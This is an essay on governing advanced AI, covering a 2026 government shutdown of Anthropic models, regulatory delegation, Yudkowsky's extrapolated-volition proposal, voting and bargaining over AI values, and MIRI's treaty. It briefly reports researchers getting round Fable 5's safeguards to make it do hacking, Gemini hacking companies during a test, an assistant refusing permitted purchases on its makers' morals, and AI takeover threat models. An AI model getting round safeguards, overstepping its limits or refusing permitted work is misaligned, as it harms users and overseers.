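On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group of critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They wrote that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI "yet races to build it first", and that it had "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* attributes the statement to the Center for AI Safety, but the centre's own *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) describes the centre as having joined a coalition. The signatories included the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, and Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI to develop faster. Another was Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, which in a 2001 study had preferred trusting researchers to regulating them.

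"Quietly" is unfair to the February decision, because Anthropic announced it in a long post that gave its reasons. The charge of racing has better support. In its filing for investors, Anthropic described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next, and Claude reportedly accounted for more than 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September. The charge about lobbying refers to the California and New York bills. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had made almost the opposite complaint, accusing an Anthropic co-founder of "fear-mongering" to win regulations that suited the company. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought Anthropic's leaders were sincere, but even sincere executives have a conflict of interest when they help to write the rules for their own company.

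Anthropic did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). But twelve days after the statement, Amodei (2026) defended the company's strategy, which he calls a "Race to the Top", in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in the same practices. He admits that this works better when Anthropic is ahead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this is a bad trade, because even the best safety practices at Anthropic are "woefully inadequate" and a company can also set an example from second place.

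The essay also announced the delay to Anthropic's next model. Nine months after dropping its promise to pause, the company had paused anyway, at least for the first stage of training. Amodei wrote that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic was three months ahead, a six-week delay would halve its lead. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the shares rose 15.9 per cent that day. One day's trading proves little, but it is some evidence against the idea that caution always lowers a company's share price.

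OpenAI also halted the rollout of its GPT-6.1 Astra model in September after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU. This is what Yudkowsky hoped bright researchers would do. The same month, however, Google disclosed that its Gemini model had hacked into three companies during a test in May, and it made the disclosure only after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*. It is hard to rely on companies to restrain themselves if the public learns about their failures four months later.

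Amodei does not think voluntary measures are enough. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he presented Anthropic's recent steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments. He argued that even one company refusing to follow good practice could endanger the public, and he asked for compulsory rules like those for aircraft and medicines. He also wanted federal law to set minimum standards that states could exceed, although the bill Anthropic had circulated in October would have overridden some state laws.

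Companies cannot easily solve the problem by agreeing among themselves either. In an earlier essay from September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) notes that some useful forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. Under competition law, an agreement between rivals to release better products more slowly is suspect, usually for good reason. At the end of September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is voluntary, so it does not help with a company that refuses to take part.

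### A shutdown by letter

The federal government can compel companies, and in June 2026 it showed how quickly it could do so. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on testing advanced models. Less than two weeks earlier he had postponed a ceremony for a similar order because he feared it would weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). The order told officials to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their strongest models for up to 30 days before releasing them to selected partners. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause saying that nothing in that section authorised compulsory licensing. Just Security argues that Trump could not lawfully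 have required licences without an existing statute or a new one from Congress.

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department turned to export controls. It ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from its new model, Fable 5, and a more restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Amazon researchers had reportedly got round Fable 5's safeguards and made it do hacking tasks it was supposed to refuse. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that the company may have had as little as ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening.

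No legislature could have acted so fast. If Fable 5 had been about to help someone black out a city, the hours saved might have justified the whole episode. The government also got lasting commitments from Anthropic. By the time the department lifted the controls and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, the company had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with officials on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 remained available only to approved American organisations.

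But outsiders have no good way to judge whether the shutdown was necessary, because officials never disclosed a specific threat. Anthropic said that other models could already do what the Amazon researchers had made Fable 5 do, and that people defending computer systems did it routinely. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same argument in an open letter. If they were right, the order deprived defenders of a useful tool for nineteen days without protecting anyone. A White House official told *Politico* that export controls were a last resort after hours of begging the company to cooperate, but that doesn't explain what threat the government feared.

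Export controls are also poorly suited to the purpose. They restrict foreigners' access to a technology, so they work much better against a foreign spy or hacker than against an American criminal. They would do little about a dangerous model that an American company used only among its American staff, which is one of the situations that worry people about loss of control. The order still affected people all over the world. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that President Macron of France warned at a summit in June that America would hurt its own AI companies if it could "turn off the switch" from one day to the next. Foreign customers can download Chinese models instead, which the Commerce Department cannot recall.

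The shutdown still led to bargaining, as Anthropic and the department privately negotiated the terms for restoring access. The government normally publishes its rules in the Federal Register, but nothing about the episode appeared there, so other companies could not learn from it what would get a model banned or unbanned.

### The secret framework

On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations vetted by the government. The restriction lasted two weeks, and Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributes it to pressure from the administration. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the supposedly voluntary testing programme had been an involuntary licensing system from the start. After what had happened to Anthropic, OpenAI could hardly refuse a request from the White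 House.

Competence was also a problem. Saif Khan, who had advised the Biden administration on technology, said officials lacked preparation and expert staff because they had earlier dismissed the risks. According to PYMNTS, he called the result an "almost vibes-based system" for approving models. Khan served the other party's president, but his complaint fits the events, since the government improvised even though it had known for months that models were getting better at hacking.

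The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. It was still secret in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions*, a *Lawfare* article (Conner 2026), listed basic things outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covered, who had access to the document, and whether participating companies could also share their models with foreign governments.

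A published list of hacking tests would help people cheat on them, which is a good reason to keep some of this secret. But De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that the government has solved this problem before. For decades it published the encryption key length that made a product subject to export controls, but kept its assessment methods classified. It could likewise publish the abilities that trigger a review of an AI model and keep the tests secret. De Mooy considers government review before release reasonable in principle, but objects to leaving it to officials' discretion.

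Discretion also makes the system fragile. A president who considers AI catastrophe a hoax, as Trump does, can stop reviewing models as quickly as he started, and outsiders might not know. A successor could also use the same informal pressure against a company for political reasons. Congress could limit both kinds of abuse by setting criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal, but it would have to pass a law to do so.

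### Leaving the details to experts

Legislators can also bargain over a goal and let specialists work out the technical rules, which is called delegation. The best-known example is probably aviation. In 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing 128 people. Two years later Congress created what is now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and told it to set minimum safety standards for aircraft, leaving it to decide details such as how strong a wing should be.

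One of the standards shows what specialists can do with such a mandate. A failure that would destroy a large airliner must be "extremely improbable", which the FAA's guidance takes to mean about one in a billion for each hour of flight. Engineers derived the number from the accident record. Airliners had roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, and about a tenth of those came from faults in the aircraft's systems, or one per ten million hours. The engineers assumed that an aircraft had about a hundred such possible failures and divided the risk equally among them, which gives one in a billion. No member of Congress voted for that figure, and airlines and passengers' groups seem unlikely to have reached it by bargaining.

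The standard specifies a result and leaves the design to the manufacturer, which addresses much of what Yudkowsky feared in 2001. The system has worked very well. For almost sixteen years from February 2009, no accident on a large American passenger airline killed more than one person. Pilots, airlines and accident investigators deserve much of the credit, but they worked within rules that the FAA could enforce and update without a new act of Congress.

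The main weakness of delegation is capture, which happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. The FAA lacks the staff and expertise to certify aircraft alone, so it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the work. Boeing's 737 MAX had software that could push the nose down because of a single faulty sensor. Boeing underestimated the danger, and the FAA approved the aircraft. Two of them crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash, and the FAA did so two days later. Congress tightened the certification rules in 2020.

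An AI regulator would depend even more on the companies, which have most of the experts and nearly all the computing power. Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with access like an employee's, and compares them to the supervisors regulators place in banks. But supervisors had identified serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed in March 2023, and the Federal Reserve's own review found that they had not done enough to make the bank fix them.

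A regulator can also fall behind. American agencies usually have to publish a draft rule, invite comments and answer them, which often takes more than a year. Even Anthropic, which did not have to consult anybody, could not finish its own biology research before more powerful models appeared. Congress could let an agency issue temporary rules first and take comments afterwards, as agencies can already do in some emergencies. But it would have to grant this power explicitly, because courts stopped deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws in 2024.

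The FAA also had a long record of crashes to learn from, but an AI regulator would have no such record for a loss of control that nobody survives. An expert's estimate of that risk might not be much better than a senator's, though experts would be more likely to notice which of a company's tests were worthless.

Congress can make capture less likely by giving a regulator only one job. Until 1996, the FAA had a duty to promote aviation as well as make it safe. Congress removed the promotional duty that year, after a crash in Florida killed 110 people. In 1974, Congress had broken up the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The three leading AI bills of December 2026 would put their new regulator in the Commerce Department, whose main purpose is to promote American business.

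## Can people who disagree settle what an AI should value?

Regulators can check a company's safety tests without deciding what its AI should value, but somebody has to decide, and so far AI companies have mostly done so themselves. In 2001 Yudkowsky expected this decision to cause little trouble because he thought people disagreed only about superficial parts of morality. In 2004 he proposed that the AI work out what people would agree on, so that nobody would have to bargain over its values.

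### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Handing him box A would follow his decision without giving him what he wants. Yudkowsky uses "volition" to mean what Fred would choose if he knew better, and he wanted an AI to estimate the volition of everyone on Earth.

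The AI would model each person's mind and predict what that person would want after four improvements. First, they would know more. Second, they would think faster, and so notice simpler ways to get what they want. Third, they would be more like the person they wish to be. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve and tells himself that Steve is dangerous, when in fact he hates Steve and believes that hatred never justifies killing. If Fred were more like the person he wishes to be, he would not want to kill Steve. Fourth, people would have "grown up farther together", because nobody forms moral views in isolation.

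The AI would then compare the results and act only where people's improved wishes agreed. Where the future depended on choices people had not yet made, it would leave their options open. If the wishes were too confused to interpret, it would call a programmer or shut itself down.

Yudkowsky wrote that a strong, clear wish of 10 per cent of humanity might counter a weak, muddled wish of 60 per cent, so agreement here does not mean a majority vote. He gave no formula, but suppose the AI rates the strength of each wish from 1 to 10. Sixty people with a wish of strength 1 add up to 60, and ten people with a wish of strength 10 add up to 100. Legislatures cannot easily count this way, because everyone would claim to care at strength 10. An AI that read people's minds would not have to rely on what they claimed, but it would still need a scale on which one person's 10 equals another's, and the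 theory does not supply one.

The AI would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. In Yudkowsky's example, there is an 80 per cent chance that people's distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons that nobody alive can follow. That is a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes, but not to fill people's lives with cheesecake.

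This bias works rather like a veto point, and Yudkowsky had second thoughts about it within two days of writing the essay. If changing the AI's procedure also required broad agreement, humanity might be stuck with the programmers' first guess. He decided he wanted compromise in making rules but not in making rules about rules, because people who must compromise on how to abandon compromise will probably never abandon it. A large enough majority might therefore rewrite the whole procedure.

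That puts minorities at risk. Yudkowsky accepted that if 80 per cent of people were still selfish after the improvements, they might disenfranchise the other 20 per cent. He refused to prevent this with a bill of rights, because he expected to get at least three rights in ten wrong. The programmers could appoint a "Last Judge" to review the predicted outcome and either approve it or stop the AI. They could not adjust the outcome to their taste, which he regarded as taking over the world.

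One aim of the design was to give people no reason to fight over it. Yudkowsky imagined al-Qaeda programmers who are clever enough to build a safe AI and afraid of making a mistake. They ask what advice they would give an atheist American Jew who was building one. He would ignore advice to obey the Qur'an, so they would do better to tell him to distrust his present opinions and include the whole world in the extrapolation, which is also what he would tell them.

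The argument is ingenious, and it persuades people who suspect they might be wrong. But it gives no reason to compromise to a builder who is certain of being right or who wants to rule the world. Yudkowsky did not know whether even the cautious projects would find something to fight over.

### Hibbard's objections

Hibbard thought the theory improved on the 2001 guidelines because it defined its key words. But in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) doubted that the extrapolation would give an answer. An AI that predicts how people will develop can only assign probabilities to many possible futures, and people may want different things in each. Hibbard found it hard to imagine one set of wishes that held across them all, however powerful the AI.

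Yudkowsky's partial answer was that crowds are easier to predict than individuals. An AI might be 99 per cent sure that between 78 and 82 per cent of people would support a proposal, without knowing what any particular person would think. This addresses uncertainty but not disagreement, since about a fifth of people would still not support the proposal.

Disagreement may even grow as people think harder. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from a research group that studies the long-term effects of advanced AI, compares moral reflection to a walk. Two people who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions will still be close together after ten metres, but far apart after a hundred miles. The essay argues that people now agree on the value of health and wealth largely because these help with almost any goal. Once AI supplies plenty of both, people will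 have to decide what to use them for. Someone who wants as much pleasure as possible and someone who wants to achieve their ambitions would both benefit from a good doctor today, but their ideal lives might have very little in common.

Extrapolating people's wishes could still be useful even if they didn't fully agree. Yudkowsky thought of it partly as "emergency first aid" for humanity, and guessed that people's wishes would agree most where the need was most obvious. Nearly everyone would presumably want an AI to prevent human extinction. But an AI that acted only on such wishes would leave most moral disputes unresolved.

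Hibbard's other objection was political, and it has aged better. If the institute's AI found no agreement and shut itself down, nothing would stop another group from building an AI that did not ask. Hibbard named Google, IBM, Microsoft, the Pentagon and the Japanese government as better-funded rivals. Even if the institute won, he expected the US government to take over the project and threaten the staff with prison if they continued or publicised their work. He said this had happened to George Davida, a Wisconsin engineering professor who tried to patent an encryption device in 1977. (The government withdrew its secrecy order against Davida in 1978 after a public outcry, which rather supports Hibbard's faith in public pressure.)

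In his essay, Yudkowsky called arguing about politics a distraction, since a careless builder's AI would kill everyone whatever the builder believed. But if careless builders are that dangerous, somebody has to stop them. Even if the theory gives people no reason to fight over the values of one AI, they would still have strong reason to fight over who builds the first one.

### Why voting may not settle it

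Yudkowsky's method needs an AI that can read billions of minds. People could vote instead. Suppose three groups of voters disagree about which aim an AI should put first when its aims conflict.

| Share of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34% | Freedom | Happiness | Nature |
| 35% | Happiness | Nature | Freedom |
| 31% | Nature | Freedom | Happiness |

Sixty-five per cent of voters prefer freedom to happiness and 69 per cent prefer happiness to nature, yet 66 per cent prefer nature to freedom. Each voter's preferences are consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle. Whichever of these aims the AI puts first, about two thirds of voters would prefer one of the other two.

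Whoever arranges the votes can then choose the winner, because the aim that enters last always wins. If people first decide between freedom and happiness, freedom wins but loses to nature in the next vote. If they start with happiness and nature, happiness wins but then loses to freedom.

Another method is to give two points for a first choice and one for a second. For every hundred voters, happiness gets 104 points, freedom 99 and nature 97, so happiness wins. If the second group then comes to like nature less and moves it to the bottom of its list, freedom gains 35 points and beats happiness by 134 to 104, even though nobody has changed their mind about which of those two they prefer.

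The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that such trouble is unavoidable. His theorem covers methods that turn individual rankings into a group ranking without circles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* lists his conditions. The method must work for any set of consistent individual rankings. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group must too. No single person's preferences may always prevail. The group's choice between two options must depend only on how people rank those two. No method meets all these conditions when there are three or more options. Majority voting can produce circles, and the points system breaks the last condition.

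But votes cannot go in circles if the options lie along a line and everyone prefers those closer to their own favourite. How cautious an AI should be with medical advice is probably such a question. If so, the middle voter's favourite beats every other option. Arrow's theorem covers only rankings, so a method that counts how strongly people feel, as Yudkowsky's would, can avoid the theorem's limits, but that brings back the problem of comparing one person's score of 10 with another's.

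Even a clear majority can choose badly. Forethought points out that a majority might ban things it cares little about but a minority values highly. Such a ban would hurt the minority a great deal and benefit the majority very little, and bargaining can prevent this kind of waste.

### Bargaining over values

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) suggested that a person who is unsure which moral theory is right could imagine a parliament to which each theory sends delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person does what they decide. Bostrom called this a kind of metaphor that was not exactly correct. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) made it more definite by using proportional chances voting, in which an option with 31 per cent of the votes has a 31 per cent chance of winning. This gives small factions something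 to trade, whereas under majority rule a theory with 51 per cent of the delegates could ignore the rest.

Delegates could also represent groups of people. Suppose each of the three groups in the table values its first choice at 10, its second at 4 and its third at 0. If they all vote for their favourites, the lottery is worth between 4.5 and 4.8 to each group. They would all do better with a mixture of the three aims that each group values at 7, so bargaining can get them out of the circle. But once the other two groups have voted for the mixture, the first group can vote for freedom instead and expect a value of about 8, so the deal holds only if something binds the delegates to their promises.

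Groups can trade more easily when they want different things. In Forethought's most hopeful example, most people want a pleasant, recognisably human future, and a minority wants as much total happiness as the universe can hold. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority every other galaxy within reach, and each would get nearly everything it wanted. Legislators make similar trades on a much smaller scale when they give way on one issue to win on another. Groups can also trade if one is more patient, or if one cares about a particular place. Sometimes the same resources can serve both sides. People who value only bliss and people who value mainly wisdom might together create a society that is both blissful and wise.

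Such trades tend to fail when both sides want as much as possible of the same resources for different ends. Forethought imagines Annie and Bob, who both care about worship but worship different gods, and Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment. Annie can probably make a better deal with Claudia than with Bob, even though her values seem closer to Bob's, because no act of worship serves both gods. Forethought worries that such conflicts will become more common, because very rich people quickly satisfy their ordinary wants and may be left with limitless ones, such as owning more galaxies than a rival.

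Threats can spoil even a good bargaining position. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice does not. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. Whether or not he gives in, Bob would have been better off if Alice had never existed. If she carries out the threat, she can do great harm with few resources. Suppose people spend 99 per cent of the world's resources on good things and 1 per cent on carrying out threats. If each unit spent on threats does as much harm as 100 units spent on good things do good, the total is 99 minus 100, and the world is worse than nothing.

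Forethought admits that it has not studied threats closely and that little has been published about them, partly because discussion might encourage them. It recommends trying hard to prevent threats, even if this requires some sacrifice. Forethought isn't sure everyone would agree to a law against threats, since people who are good at making them would lose by it.

The timing of a bargain matters too. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, argued that groups with different values may prefer a settlement to a winner-take-all fight. Two countries with even chances of winning a race to build powerful AI might both agree in advance that the winner will share. Once one of them has won, it no longer has a reason to agree. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* compares such a deal to insurance, which nobody can buy after lightning has struck the house.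 But agreeing early is also risky, because people may sign away a great deal before they understand what they are giving up.

Bargaining also favours whoever is already strong, since the weak have less to offer and more to fear if the talks fail. Some of those affected have no say in the bargain. Forethought mentions chickens, people who do not exist yet, and digital minds that somebody might design never to complain.

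### When AI companies asked the public

AI companies have tried the more modest approach of asking people what rules a chatbot should follow. The best documented case is an experiment by Anthropic and a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 American adults, chosen to match the population by age, gender, income and region. They left out people who had never heard of generative AI, because pilot runs without that filter had gone badly.

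Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on one another's statements. They cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements, which the researchers cut to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, insults and requests that training could not fulfil. Software sorted the participants into two groups by how they voted. The researchers scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other that did. They took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in Anthropic's own list of principles. The lowest score among these was about 0.72.

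Multiplying the groups' rates of support gives each group something close to a veto. If one group contains two thirds of the participants, a statement backed by all of them and by 60 per cent of the other group has the support of about 87 per cent of people, but it scores only 0.6 and fails. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) sees promise in the method but objects that it is a kind of majority rule. This objection doesn't quite apply to the two groups, but it does apply to smaller minorities. A religious community of 3 per cent whose members are scattered across both groups has no protection at all.

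The researchers trained one model on the public's principles and an otherwise identical one on Anthropic's. The two lists shared about half their ideas. The public put more weight on objectivity and on access for disabled people, and wrote more about what an AI should do than about what it should avoid. The two models did equally well at mathematics and language, but the public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. When someone asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence, while the other declined to answer.

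Public input changed the model without making it less capable. It is less clear whether the model did what the public wanted, because Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure whether it followed its principles. They also didn't ask participants to do the hardest political task, deciding what the AI should do when two principles conflict, so the model had to resolve those conflicts without public guidance. Most participants agreed about most statements, but such agreement usually ends when people have to choose between the statements.

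The public had no power over the result either. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) ranks such exercises from level 0, where a company decides alone, to level 5, where a democratic system also decides when and how to consult people. It places Anthropic's experiment at level 1 because the experiment only informed the company. Anthropic used one clause from the experiment to train a model it released. Level 2 would have required Anthropic to say in advance how it would accept or reject the public's principles, and level 3 would have required it to promise to adopt them.

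OpenAI ran an international exercise of about the same size in 2025. According to *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four possible answers to between 5 and 20 difficult prompts. OpenAI compared their rankings with those of a model instructed to apply its Model Spec, the document that describes how OpenAI's models should behave. The rankings matched about 80 per cent of the time. Most disagreements were over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

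The 80 per cent figure may be too high, because OpenAI had earlier trained the ranking model on data about human preferences, and the model might have agreed with people even where the document did not. The company adopted some of the changes that the results suggested, postponed others and rejected the rest after an internal review. It did not ask the participants whether the new wording was what they meant. OpenAI listed most of these weaknesses itself, and *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company is still investing in the method. But the exercise was still at level 1, like Anthropic's experiment two years earlier.

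A larger exercise might let people argue with one another before they vote. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, cite evidence that people who deliberate in organised forums learn more, become more moderate and more readily accept decisions that go against them. Such forums seldom hold more than a few hundred people, so Enríquez and colleagues want AI to summarise and translate for much bigger ones. They warn that AI summaries tend to leave out minority opinions, which would be a problem in a process for deciding what AI should value.

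### Would people still be free?

In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023) argues that a superintelligence would take away people's freedom however kind it was, so even a perfect consultation would not satisfy him. He relies on Philip Pettit's republican theory of liberty, in which one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices without having to consider the other's interests, whether or not it ever does. In this sense, an owner who lets a pet roam the house still dominates it, because the owner could change their mind at any time.

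On Pettit's view, a democratic government can interfere with its citizens without dominating them, because they can contest its decisions and, in the last resort, overthrow it. Sparrow points out that nearly everyone who worries about superintelligence believes that nobody could overthrow one. People pass Pettit's "eyeball test" if they can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. Sparrow expects that people would pander to a superintelligence as dogs do to their owners.

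Sparrow argues that even if the AI merely carried out what people had decided, they would have no way to stop it if it decided otherwise. Even if its makers could guarantee that it would never want to harm anyone, he thinks it would still dominate people, because it could harm them if it wanted to. He allows that freedom might survive if the AI's design made such a wish impossible. But he doubts that anyone could build that, and he fears that an AI with a fixed idea of people's interests might have the wrong one.

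The best reply is that the idea need not be fixed. Yudkowsky's AI would change its rules whenever people's considered wishes changed, and he wanted their direct votes to count for more as they grew wiser. If everything the AI does depends on what people want, its power is not arbitrary in Pettit's sense. But this reply assumes that the AI works as intended. Republican theorists want a check that still holds when the ruler turns out badly, and Yudkowsky's off switch lasts only until the programmers set the AI irrevocably in motion. After that, people could not remove the AI, even if it still responded to their wishes.

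Sparrow concludes that people should reconsider whether to research AI at all. This is consistent, though a worldwide halt would need governments with considerable power of their own, which citizens could at least contest. He also concedes that in some circumstances people should agree to become an AI's pets. One such case might be if somebody was about to build a much worse master.

### Who may impose values on whom?

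Today's chatbots don't govern anyone, but they do refuse requests, and Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, ask whether this can amount to coercion. Suppose your AI assistant will not buy meat because its makers think eating meat is wrong. The makers have limited what you can do, much as a husband limits his wife by controlling her bank account. Proof that eating meat is wrong might justify the restriction, but reasonable people disagree about morality, and even about whether moral questions have right answers, so the makers have no such proof. Supporters of democratic alignment hope to offer a political justification instead, that the rules are legitimate because the people subject to them had a say. Hibbard also wanted this in 2003.

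The argument depends on four claims: that an AI's values can coerce its users, that this coercion is unjustified, that a democratic process can justify it, and that experts cannot. Steingrüber and Baum find difficulties with all four.

Experts might handle moral uncertainty by weighing each moral theory by its probability and choosing the action with the best expected result. Suppose they are 70 per cent sure that buying meat is harmless and 30 per cent sure that it is a serious wrong. If helping a customer buy meat is worth 1 in the first case and −5 in the second, the expected value is 0.7 − 1.5, or −0.8, so the assistant should refuse. But the customer may well ask why experts who think that meat is probably fine should stop anyone from buying it.

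Deciding an AI's values democratically requires someone to choose the voting rules first, and people may reasonably reject those rules too. The values everyone can accept may also be a "lowest common denominator", too thin to guide an AI. Supporters of democracy cannot easily claim that crowds are wiser, either. If 1,001 people each have a 55 per cent chance of being right and judge independently, the majority is right about 99.9 per cent of the time, but if each has a 45 per cent chance, the majority is almost always wrong. The calculation also assumes that there is a right answer, which is itself in doubt.

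The best reply to the coercion argument is that customers can switch to another AI. An assistant that refuses to buy meat coerces nobody if other assistants will buy it, just as a vegan shop coerces nobody if there is a butcher next door. Governments could therefore protect people by preventing monopolies and making sure that AIs with different values are available. Ovadya and colleagues answer that switching is often hard, particularly when a company builds its AI into people's phones and other products. Switching would be impossible if one superintelligence ran everything, so this reply does not answer Sparrow's argument.

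Steingrüber and Baum favour a mixture of expert judgement, public participation and safeguards against monopoly, but they leave open who should decide what. A sensible test from Ovadya and colleagues is whether a decision seriously affects people who cannot opt out. People who dislike an assistant's opinion of meat can switch to another assistant, but switching doesn't protect them from a neighbour who asks an AI how to make a pathogen, so a rule against giving such help has to bind every AI. Because hardly anyone wants a plague, the values that nearly everyone shares may be enough to settle that rule.

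## Should safety advocates accept partial measures?

Legislators seldom offer a rule that binds every AI, so safety advocates usually have to choose between a weak law and none. Their choice depends partly on how many people need to support a safety plan for it to work. Yudkowsky discussed this question in 2008, when he still hoped to manage without politics, but he now wants an international treaty.

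### Everyone, a majority or one team

In "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), Yudkowsky sorted plans by how much cooperation they need. A unanimous strategy fails if even a small group refuses. A majoritarian strategy needs most of some large body, such as a legislature or the United Nations. A local strategy needs only enough talent, will and money in one place to finish a task. Yudkowsky called unanimous strategies unworkable and thought majorities took decades to build. He wrote that raising $100 million was hard but vastly easier than changing global politics.

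Yudkowsky thought partial measures might help in some circumstances. In his view, the nature of AI would determine which strategies could work, and nobody could change this by voting. If the first powerful AI cannot do catastrophic damage alone, and a majority of Friendly AIs can protect people from a few bad ones, then it is enough for most developers to behave well. Yudkowsky thought laws might help in that case, for example by making researchers publish their safety strategies or by penalising those whose AIs caused damage. Such laws would let some mistakes through, but in this scenario people could survive them. California adopted something close to the publishing rule in 2025.

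Yudkowsky thought it more likely that the first AI to cross some threshold of ability would decide everyone's future. One team could then save the world by building a Friendly AI before anyone built a worse one, though the team would have to succeed on its first try. He preferred to plan for this harder case. A design that stayed Friendly through a sudden jump in intelligence should also survive a slow rise, and people could still switch to a majoritarian strategy if no jump came.

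Yudkowsky thought that halting a technology tended to require "an impossible unanimous strategy". He would not argue for limits on supercomputers, because laptops eventually become as powerful as earlier supercomputers. Nuclear inspectors can look for large installations such as centrifuges, but he thought that people lacked only the knowledge to build dangerous AI. The institute still held roughly this view two years later, when Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) wrote in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that AI's benefits and the competitive advantage it gave would make a restrictive global treaty hard to enforce. They promoted Friendly AI instead.

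### From one team to a treaty

Yudkowsky lost confidence in the local strategy before he had much confidence in an alternative. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, he sounded gloomy about cooperation between AI developers, though he passed on a colleague's warning that such gloom can be self-fulfilling. In April 2022 he announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) calls the post ostensibly an April Fool's joke, but its complaint that humanity would not solve alignment "or even try very hard" was serious. In *Resources for Chapter 13*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call a long global ban on advanced AI development "the only real path forward".

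In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI drafted a treaty that would begin with the United States and China, with other countries joining later. Under the limits described in MIRI's *Summary* (2026), nobody could train a model with more than 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of what GPT-4 needed in 2023. Training with more than 10^22 would require approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. The draft also restricts research into more efficient training methods, because these would let people build a dangerous AI with less computing power.

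Under MIRI's 2025 proposal, owners of more than sixteen H100 chips would have to move them into monitored buildings. Sixteen cost very roughly $500,000 in 2025 and perform about 1.6 × 10^16 low-precision operations a second. A hidden cluster of that size, running continuously, would take about two years to reach the limit of 10^24 operations. Hibbard's 2003 limit was equivalent to about one H100, so by 2025 MIRI had come within a factor of sixteen of it.

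The plan looks more practical than it did in 2008 because the most capable AIs turned out to need large installations. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines TSMC uses. Inspectors could watch these few companies much more easily than they could watch everyone who might have a new idea for building AI.

Some countries might still refuse to join. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that no leader who understood the danger would want to build a superintelligence. If a leader did not understand it, they say, a coalition of great powers could threaten sanctions and, as a last resort, military force. The halt would then need the consent only of a majority strong enough to coerce the rest.

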